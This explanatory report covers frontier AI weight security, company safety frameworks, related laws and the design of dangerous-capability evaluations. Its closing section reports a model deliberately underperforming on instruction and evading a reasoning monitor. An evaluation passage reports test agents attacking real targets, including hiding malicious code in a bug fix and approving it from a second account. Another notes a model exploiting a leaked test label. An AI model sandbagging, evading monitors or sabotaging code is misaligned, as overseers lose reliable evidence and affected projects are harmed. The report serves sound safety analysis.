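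Anthropic expects theft of its models' weights to become more attractive as it closes the other routes to their abilities, according to ai.rud.is. Stricter checks on customers, limits on unrecorded use, and defences against distillation all make it harder to use a model without safeguards, but they don't make it harder to break in and steal the weights. In testimony to a US House committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood likewise called the methods for taking American AI inherently escalatory and said he expected them eventually to involve substantial support from China's security services.

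This argument is about incentives, and neither Anthropic's reasoning nor the testimony shows that anyone has yet switched from distillation to stealing weights. But it fits the way open models keep up with closed ones. Many of the companies accused of distillation publish their weights, so blocking distillation would probably widen the open-weight lag and make the closed weights worth more to a thief. A developer that succeeds in blocking it should therefore check whether its security level is still high enough. The incentive to steal will probably grow gradually, because blocking distillation completely is impractical. Lawfare observed that the US government's abandoned export controls on Mythos and Fable would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by keeping effectively everyone from using the models.

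### Stealing the know-how

A state that wants to build its own frontier models may value knowing how to make the next model more than having any existing one. In their July 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include ways to train a model, improve it after training and run it efficiently. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

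Stolen weights can be used immediately, with no further research, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Someone with those resources can apply it to one model after another, but a terrorist cell would gain little from a method for training a frontier model. Cheap ways of improving a finished model are more worrying, since a small team could use them on an open-weight model and narrow the gap with frontier models without stealing any weights.

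Insights are also harder to guard than weights. Limits on outbound data slow the theft of weights but don't stop someone from passing on an idea short enough to explain in conversation. With the help of 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways of stealing insights, most of which also apply to weights. Six are specific to insights, including drawing information out of staff in conversation, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts considered several kinds of attack feasible even for amateurs, usually because defenders make mistakes such as exposing passwords.

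The researchers set out five insight security levels, one for each of RAND's attacker classes. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that no one person holds all of it. At the second level, staff informally limit sensitive research to the teams that need it. The third level adds formal compartments, and the fourth separates them with encryption, so a spy who gets hired should reach only one area. At the fifth, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, and researchers may face travel restrictions or live on site. AI research often depends on combining ideas from different areas, so these rules would slow it down.

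A developer can choose different security levels for weights and insights, for example the fourth for weights and the second for insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. It can't neglect the weights, because they can reveal some of the methods used to make them. Weights and insights are especially closely linked when a model automates AI research, because whoever steals the weights can use them to produce new insights.

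### If open models will soon catch up

One could object that defending a model against a foreign intelligence service is expensive and achieves very little if anyone will be able to download an equally dangerous model in six months. For an older model whose equal is already free to download, there may be no good answer to this objection, and the developer should spend the money elsewhere.

The six months can be valuable for a new model. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. A stronger stolen model could put defenders under such pressure months sooner.

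In biology, a few months' delay allows less preparation because, as Amodei pointed out, defending against a new pandemic agent takes years even in the best case. But delay is still valuable when the possible harm is this large. Anthropic estimated that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If a theft brought a risk of that size forward by six months, the expected cost would be half the annual figure, or at least about a hundred billion dollars.

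The objection also treats the lag as fixed, but it depends partly on security. If someone steals a frontier model and posts it online, the lag for that model falls to zero. Open models may not keep up, either. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. Governments might require safety tests before release, as Amodei proposes for both open and closed models, and some dangerous models might then never become freely available.

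Finally, the developer is protecting more than one model. By the time an open model catches up with the current one, the developer will have trained a better one and stored it on the same systems, so a thief who kept access to those systems would stay several months ahead of everyone relying on open models. The strongest protections can also take years to build, because they require special facilities, vetted staff and separate suppliers. A developer that started work on SL5 only once it had a model that a state would make it a top priority to steal would probably have to store that model, and several of its successors, at a lower security level.

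## Setting capability thresholds and the security level for each

If a developer waits until a model is finished to decide how much security it needs, it will decide under pressure, because strict security requirements could delay the release by months. Most frontier developers therefore publish rules in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, most of which describe capability thresholds and check their evaluation results against them. The companies differ a good deal in where they set the thresholds and how much security they require at each one.

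### The rules in force in December 2026

Companies revise these documents often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, was the fifth version of 2026. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that the company was still using that version's types of levels to assess a new model in October.

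OpenAI uses version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. It still used the old thresholds in September to rate its model Astra. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, is a separate document about legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation.

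The table shows the security each company pairs with its capability thresholds. Anthropic's column lists its recommendations for the whole industry, which go further than what it promises to do alone.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons: precautions against opportunistic theft. New weapons: roughly SL4 | High (helping novices with known weapons): a set list of controls. Critical (new weapons, or making one without human help): stop development until OpenAI has specified the controls | SL2 with additions ("2+") |
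| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: the same list. Critical: stop development, as above | 2+ |
| AI research | Full automation or dramatic acceleration: roughly SL4 | High (a skilled assistant for every researcher): the same list. Critical (full automation): stop development, as above | SL3 for accelerating it, SL4 for automating it (2025 recommendation) |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Dropped from the framework in 2025 | 2+ |

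### What each company asks for

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or stealing the weights. Anthropic expects that making this argument will require protecting the weights against opportunistic theft, with precautions such as central control over software updates and outside applications.

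This is less than the SL3 that a well-resourced terrorist organisation would call for. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for its own models, but despite the similar name these don't match RAND's SL3. RAND's level covers insiders, whereas in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, having earlier excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for a state. It reasoned that the danger comes from large numbers of people having an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject) than through theft. This reasoning is fair for a terrorist cell that keeps what it steals, but less convincing for a thief who posts the weights online, which would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

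Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns a better-equipped attacker, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model meets the threshold if this team could use it to design and deploy a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 without one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have had to recruit. For such a model, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

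It recommends the same for automated research. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible reason. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a year in which computing power and efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain.

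The recommended security looks low for the stated aim. Anthropic wants a strong argument that even a team backed by a top-tier state would not become significantly more dangerous by stealing the weights. SL4 is not meant to stop a state's few highest-priority operations, and stealing a model that automates AI research could well be one of them. Anthropic does leave room to adjust the level, which it would base on the strongest plausible attackers not subject to credible industry-wide safety rules. A state that joined such a regime would therefore no longer count as a threat.

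Anthropic's remaining threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, such that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later on. This threshold has no security level for the weights because the danger comes from a model already in use inside the company. Anthropic recommends restricting what the model can access, reviewing its code and monitoring its behaviour.

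OpenAI uses two levels in each of three areas. At the High level, a model significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. At the Critical level, it creates a new kind of risk. Every High model needs the same security controls, including layered defences, strict limits on staff access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits. OpenAI had not written a security standard for Critical models when it published the framework, but it promised to halt development until it had one.

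Google's levels refer to RAND's scale. In 2025 Google recommended SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, reasoning that a leak could be highly damaging but attackers with few resources were unlikely to manage the theft. This left a gap, because SL2 does not stop organised criminals or corrupt employees. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the April 2026 version of the framework moved weapons, cyberattack and manipulation to 2+. The new standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. RAND defines SL3 by those same attackers, so Google now has much the same aim as SL3 without adopting that level by name.

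Google DeepMind (2025) recommended SL3 for a model that accelerates AI research and SL4 for one that automates it. It feared that if such abilities spread uncontrolled, society would struggle to keep up with the pace of AI development. It presented its recommended levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and noted that its own practices might exceed them in places.

### Real-world ability or test score

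A company can define a threshold by what a model would let people do in the world, or by its score on a particular test. All three companies now use real-world descriptions. These descriptions are more closely tied to harm than a score on a virology exam is, but they are hard to apply.

The invented model Heron raised students' success at writing a virus protocol from 20% to 60%. Evaluators could disagree about whether this result meets Anthropic's threshold, which requires "significant" help with making and using a weapon. One could say that tripling the success rate is plainly significant, while another could answer that the students only wrote a document and that most of them would fail in a laboratory.

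Defining the threshold as a test score would settle the argument in advance. If the developer had written that a 40% success rate triggers SL3, Heron's 60% would trigger it. But tests go out of date faster than policies. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had replaced some of the tasks named in the policy with better ones, though the ambiguous text could be read as requiring it to change the policy first. It then stopped naming tests in advance, because they could miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted.

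OpenAI combines the two approaches. Its thresholds describe real-world abilities, but it also sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached the level. Setting these scores beforehand gives the company less room to explain away an awkward result. An internal group of company leaders then reviews all the evidence and can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials. The final judgement is still discretionary, and the leadership can reject the group's advice.

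The automated-research threshold shows how hard it can be to define a real-world ability. Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and rewrote it in 2026. In April it clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI, because readers could have taken it to mean twice the productivity of researchers. In July it considered a case where AI tools make progress far faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic decided that this would not count as dramatic acceleration, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process.

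The decision makes sense for that purpose, but it fits weight security badly. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its former pace without AI tools, and the tools keep it steady. Under the July wording, this is not dramatic acceleration. A state without such tools would still want to steal the weights, because the model could double its own pace of progress. Yet the threshold would not call for SL4 unless the model could also replace all of Anthropic's researchers.

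OpenAI uses a different threshold. One of its signs of Critical capability is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting for several months. Measured from the same starting pace, a tripling of the rate of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's speed threshold, although OpenAI would also count a superhuman research agent as Critical. These measures can confirm faster progress only after it has lasted for months, and during that time the model responsible is already on the company's servers at whatever security level it had before.

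Thresholds for uplift also need a baseline against which to measure a model's help. OpenAI's baseline for help to novices is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's baseline for help with new weapons is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed date keeps the threshold from drifting. If each model were compared only with the one before, every improvement might look small and no model would ever cross the threshold.

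A fixed baseline doesn't measure what a thief would gain from stealing a model today, because the thief can also use today's open-weight models. OpenAI addresses this separately. If another developer releases a model at a High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it publicly acknowledges the change, and that it remains more protective than the other developer. OpenAI can easily meet the last condition when the other model is freely downloadable, because published weights have no security. In that case, how far OpenAI can lower its requirements depends almost entirely on the condition about overall risk.

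### One level or several, and how much margin

With a single threshold, a developer moves in one step from ordinary security to the strongest it will ever apply. Anthropic's recommendations come close to this, going from precautions against opportunistic theft to roughly SL4 with nothing resembling SL3 in between. A model that did half the work of an AI research team would already interest a foreign state, yet it could stay below the automated-research threshold. Anthropic concedes that adding earlier or more measurable thresholds there, with less demanding protections, may be sensible.

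Having several security levels helps only if the security differs where the threats differ. OpenAI's High level requires the same controls whether a model can help amateurs with biology or can serve as a research engineer for every employee. Terrorists are the most likely to steal the first model, and states the second, so identical controls are probably too strict for the first or too weak for the second. Google separates these risks more finely, with security level 2+ for misuse and two higher levels for AI research.

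The levels also need not match across different dangers. Anthropic began with a single scale, on which each level had its own set of capabilities and protections. By March 2025 it had concluded that capability thresholds don't naturally group this way, and it dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next level before reaching it.

A threshold should be far enough below the dangerous level that the developer has time to build the security before a model requires it. Anthropic's 2023 policy required its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in method) short of the dangerous level. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this margin, and that the science was too immature to predict how large a margin should be. It replaced the sixfold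 margin with a requirement to show that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

The sixfold margin was hard to defend, but an outsider could check what it implied. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If it grows 81-fold a year, the margin lasts about five months. Neither is long enough to prepare for SL5, which can take years. "Sufficiently far" could mean a longer or shorter period, and a reader can't tell which.

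In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its critical levels in some areas. When a model reaches one, Google assesses the risk and applies proportionate protections without waiting for the critical level. OpenAI also says it will begin work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Both policies depend on the developer noticing early that a model is nearing a threshold, which is difficult when ability jumps between one model and the next, as hacking ability did in April 2026.

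### Naming attackers or listing controls

A company has to specify what security is required when a model crosses a capability threshold. It can name the attackers the security must stop, as Google and Anthropic do by referring to RAND's security levels, or list the required controls, as OpenAI does for models that reach its High capability threshold.

Lists are easier to check, because an auditor can find out whether staff log in with a second device or whether two people approve a change to critical systems. But a company can have every item on OpenAI's list and still not know whether a criminal syndicate could get in, because the list isn't tied to any particular attacker. Some items are also vague, such as the one stating that access to a High model "may require additional approvals". The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the sections on safeguards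 generally set no standard for how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment.

Anthropic moved away from specifying controls in two steps. In 2024 it replaced detailed requirements with descriptions of the outcome it wanted. In 2026 it stopped defining future safety levels by lists, which it had found "overly rigid". It now sets out what argument a developer should be able to make, and about which attackers. This lets a developer address new kinds of attack that were not on any list, but a weak argument can pass if the company making it is also the judge. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

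Defining a security standard by naming attackers also has a weakness, because a company can lower the requirement by changing which attackers count. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders with a small edit to a footnote. The standard kept its name but no longer covered a group of people with some of the best opportunities to steal the weights.

The two methods work better together. RAND's scale combines them, so a developer can state its aim and an auditor has measures to inspect. But experts dispute the measures above SL3, so a company that promises SL4 is promising an outcome that is hard to prove. A promise of security "roughly in line with" SL4 is even less precise.

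### The missing cyber threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although hacking is among the abilities that have improved fastest in AI models. A hypothetical model, Kestrel, shows the effect. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without help, but it performs poorly in biology and is no use for AI research. Under OpenAI's rules, Kestrel is a Critical model, and the company must halt development until it has specified the security measures. Under Google's rules, it needs at least security level 2+. Under Anthropic's, it crosses neither of the weapons thresholds nor the one for automated research. The threshold for misaligned AI might apply if the company relied heavily on Kestrel, but that threshold sets no security level for the weights.

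Frontier models' capabilities are rarely so uneven. Anthropic's recent models already have ASL-3 protections because of their biology capabilities, and those protections also make it harder for a criminal gang to obtain a model for hacking. The gap matters for models with enough hacking ability that a foreign intelligence service would make a serious effort to obtain them. ASL-3 does not cover the most capable state attackers, and under Anthropic's policy no level of hacking ability triggers stronger protections.

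Anthropic responds to cyber risk with limited releases and extra deployment safeguards, but these would not restrain someone who stole the weights. Anthropic may have left cyberattacks out because its policy focuses on the worst outcomes, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems, which few cyberattacks would cause. OpenAI sets a lower bar of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

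OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability applies to a model that automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or finds and exploits "operationally relevant" flaws, but evaluators can disagree about what both phrases mean. The 2025 commentary on OpenAI's framework raised more concern about this threshold than about the others. The lack of a security standard for the Critical level became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the first model to reach that level.

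### How a review scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The reviewers, from SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

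The review begins by describing a complete rule. The company states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard of protection, commits to meeting the standard whenever the sign appears, and explains why the standard would keep the risk within the stated limit. If it can't meet the standard, it pauses. For example, a rule about model weights might require that, if a model raises novices' success at a set task above 40%, outside testers with the resources of a criminal syndicate have tried and failed to reach the weights. The company would also explain why meeting this standard keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophic theft below a stated figure.

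None of the companies came close to this. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a stated tolerance, a reader can't tell why a threshold calls for SL2 and not SL3. The median score was 17% for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, and 21% for treating risk, which includes security.

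Stelling and colleagues also found that companies kept a lot of discretion through phrases such as "may consider", and that some had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. For example, OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards after a rival's release, though the conditions it sets would slow this decline.

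The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn from accidents, while AI companies are writing rules for abilities that don't exist yet. However, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from not taking steps that at least one competitor had already taken.

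The reviewers scored companies' written policies rather than their practices, and mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company with a vague framework could still have excellent security. The ranking is also a year old. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and now treats many of its strictest standards as recommendations, because it can't commit to them unilaterally. Google has raised its security level for misuse. The two companies' scores may therefore not apply to their current documents.

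### What the law asks

Lawmakers have largely built on the companies' own frameworks. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. They must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and take into account their models' current and likely future capabilities.

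This settles one of the drafting choices, since a list of controls alone is not enough. A signatory whose own standard leaves out insiders must still address them under the Code. But the Code lets each developer choose its security goal based on its models' capabilities, and does not require SL3 or SL4 for any particular capability.

The legal duties also cover dangers that some companies' own policies omit. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, but the framework it published in May 2026 for European and Californian law covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. A reader may therefore need two documents with different thresholds to find out what a company has promised about a given danger.

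California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they secure unreleased weights. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

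Enforcing a company's own commitments gives them more weight, but it also encourages the company to word them cautiously. A court could recognise a breach if a developer had promised SL4 for a model with a defined capability, but a breach would be much harder to establish if the developer had promised only "appropriate" security. The fine is also small compared with the cost of building a frontier model, so the publicity may matter more than the money.

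None of these laws makes the companies' thresholds comparable. OpenAI's "High", Google's critical levels and Anthropic's thresholds all mark serious danger, but a model could cross one and not the others, as Kestrel does. A proposal in Congress in November 2026 called for a common hazard scale. If every developer had to rate its models on the same scale, a government could see when two companies protected equally dangerous models to different standards. But someone would still have to decide which attackers developers must stop at each hazard level, and who would judge a developer's claim to have done so.

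## Running evaluations that can support the decision

To keep a model's weights at a lower security level, a developer needs a rule-out, which is a finding that the model is sufficiently far below the capability threshold for a higher level. A rule-out is harder to establish than a finding that the model has a dangerous capability. Breaking into a well-defended server once shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have lacked a tool, refused part of the task or failed by chance. A thief with the same weights could then succeed where the testers failed, so the testers have to try at least as hard as the thief would.

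### Testing what a thief would have

Someone who steals a model's weights can train away its refusals, connect it to any software, train it further for a particular task and let it try as often as their computing power allows. When an evaluation will inform a decision about weight security, elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, should therefore go as far as a thief could.

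Tests of a model's public version can fall well short of measuring what a thief could do with the stolen model. When outside organisations tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5, it refused some of their prompts or Anthropic's system passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so the score would measure Opus 4.8. A thief would have the stronger model without the system that reroutes prompts.

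Developers avoid this problem by testing a helpful-only version. If they test a model that still refuses, they have to decide how to count the refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down. Astra got 63% right, below OpenAI's mark of 80%, which is the score for always choosing the experts' most common answer. With refusals counted as correct, it got 90%. These percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Of these three methods, only counting refusals as wrong puts Astra below the mark.

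The helpful-only version sometimes scores lower than the ordinary version. On a task of predicting how mutations change a human protein, Astra's ordinary version scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35, where 1 is a perfect score. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is the right choice when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability.

A model's results also depend on the tools and time it is given. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 hacking challenges on systems without internet access. Astra solved 86 of them, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its usual defences in place. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, up to 64 subagents to share the work, and more than a day. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into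 the official release. The targets differed, so tools and time may not explain the whole difference in results, but if the browser test had ended after one day, Astra would not have broken into either version.

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what Astra can do, because further training, longer runs or different tools might bring out more. A developer can get a closer estimate by training a test copy on tasks similar to the dangerous one, as someone who stole the model might. But this deliberately creates a more dangerous model, which the developer would also have to guard.

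Realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with internet access and without the usual safeguards. ai.rud.is reports that in ten of the runs, models took action against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, and used a second account to approve the change. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because a stolen copy of the model would have that access.

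Developers have sometimes left out much simpler measures. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several answers. Testers who take only one answer can badly underestimate a model that succeeds once in ten attempts. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began tracking such gaps.

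Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Models can improve more over a longer interval, so the developer needs a larger safety margin. But Anthropic had just admitted that it could not reliably establish the sixfold margin it had promised. Any ability that testers miss also reduces the margin, even before the model improves.

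### From question sets to laboratory studies

Evaluators can choose among several kinds of evidence. The more closely a test resembles the real harm, the more it tends to cost.

| Kind of evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Experts write the questions once, and each run is cheap | Answering a question is not the same as doing the work |
| Automated agent tasks | Engineers have to build and maintain realistic environments | Models can find shortcuts, leaked clues or problems they have seen before |
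| Expert red-teaming | Days or weeks of scarce specialists' time | The result depends on a few people's skill and judgement |
| Controlled uplift trials | Dozens or hundreds of participants | Most trials end with a written plan |
| Laboratory studies | Months of work with trained staff and safe facilities | The model may be out of date before the results arrive |

Question sets that cover similar skills can give different results. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions on problems in virology experiments. Astra scored 56%, while 36 virologists had averaged 22%. On another 108 questions about finding errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored 41%, below the 54% that marks the 80th percentile of PhD scientists. It stayed below that mark even when refusals were counted as correct. A developer that had used only the protocol questions could have reported that it had ruled out the dangerous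 capability. Astra passed the thresholds on three of OpenAI's four tests of how well a model can help novices, so the company treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

**Automated agent tasks** give the model tools and a goal, and software checks whether it succeeds. This is closer to real work, but the test environment can reveal the answer. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to find which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true". The final model scored 0%. Picking one candidate at random would have been right a fifth of the time, so the score may reflect confusion about the task more than ignorance of biology. OpenAI has retired the test. It also stopped using a set of AI research questions after finding that some were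 impossible to solve under the test conditions, which would make any model look less capable than it is.

Test problems covered in a model's training data can make the model look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on this version, and it used two previously unknown flaws.

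OpenAI used four agent tasks to rule out that Astra could help develop new biological weapons. The tasks are harmless stand-ins, such as predicting how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, and Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold on all four. This is respectable evidence, because the tasks differ and three of them use unpublished data that the model can't have memorised. However, OpenAI set the thresholds for those three partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and says that choosing thresholds was difficult. On the fourth task, predicting whether altered virus shells will form properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI's conclusion also assumes that a model that does badly on the stand-ins would do badly at designing a pathogen.

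In **expert red-teaming**, specialists push the model as far as they can and judge what it produces. Their judgment can correct an automated score. In SecureBio's tests, one of Astra's answers about evading DNA order screening was the first to receive full marks, but expert reviewers doubted that it would be efficient or reliable in practice.

Evaluators also have to decide how much the experts may help. In the browser test, OpenAI allowed them to supervise Astra but not to offer ideas, because it wanted to know what the model could do alone. An intelligence service with stolen weights would have its own hackers guide the model, so a decision between SL3 and SL4 also calls for a test in which experts help.

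**Controlled uplift trials** directly measure how much danger a model adds. Anthropic ran one on virology and another on a catastrophic biology scenario for Claude Mythos Preview, alongside expert red-teaming and automated tests.

Small trials can miss large effects. Suppose 6 of 20 people succeed with the model and 2 of 20 succeed without it. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but a standard significance test gives a p-value of 0.24, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. An evaluator could truthfully report no significant effect. To support a rule-out, the evaluator has to report the largest effect consistent with the results.

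An average can also hide the results for the people who matter most. The August risk report cites a study of 2025 models that found 1.42-fold uplift. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz worried less about a figure like that than about a model that lets people do something they otherwise could not do at all.

**Laboratory studies** have people carry out the physical steps, usually with harmless materials. They test whether written advice works with real equipment, which the cheaper methods can't show. They are also slow. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its view that Astra should count as High in biology, but it had to decide how to protect the model before it could get those results.

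### What a run of failures can show

Suppose a model fails all 20 independent attempts at a task. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. The testers can therefore rule out only success rates above about 14% at 95% confidence. After n straight failures, the highest success rate they can't rule out at that confidence level is roughly 3/n.

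Someone who steals a model can keep retrying a task. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Testers who made only 20 attempts with the same model would have a 36% chance of seeing no successes.

This table shows how many failures it takes to limit what a thief could achieve in 50 attempts.

| Straight failures in testing | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
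|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Few evaluators can afford 3,000 runs of a task that takes a model several hours. Irregular's hardest category, Elite, had only seven challenges, and Astra solved none of them. If these were seven independent attempts at equally hard problems, the true success rate could still be as high as 35%.

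The arithmetic depends on the attempts being independent, and often they aren't. A model may fail every time because it lacks one fact, in which case more attempts won't help. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts across 100 tasks. With 50 attempts at each task, it would solve about 92 of them if it has a 5% chance on each, but only five if it always solves those five and never solves the others. Testers can distinguish these cases by running each task many times and reporting both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once. Astra's average success rate on Irregular's test of long attacks was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten challenges at least once.

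Dependence between attempts can also make a model look safer than it is. If a broken tool caused all 20 failures, the testers have learned little more from them than from one failure. Someone who steals the model can study each failure and change their approach, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

The thief also has to recognise success. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked. Someone who asks for 50 virus protocols, each with a 5% chance of being sound, would get two or three sound ones on average, but might need months in a laboratory to find out which. The 92% chance of at least one success is therefore a more useful figure for hacking than for biology.

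### Looking for deliberate underperformance

The statistics also assume that the model performs as well as it can. If it deliberately underperforms (called sandbagging), a thief might still reach the hidden ability by retraining the model or using it in a setting where it has no reason to underperform.

OpenAI tested whether it could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling Astra to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another AI model monitored Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't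 reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment shows that it can, not that it is inclined to. When OpenAI told it only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it didn't hide the sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. But a poor monitor could miss it, so a developer that reports finding none should also report how often its monitor catches sandbagging that testers have asked for.

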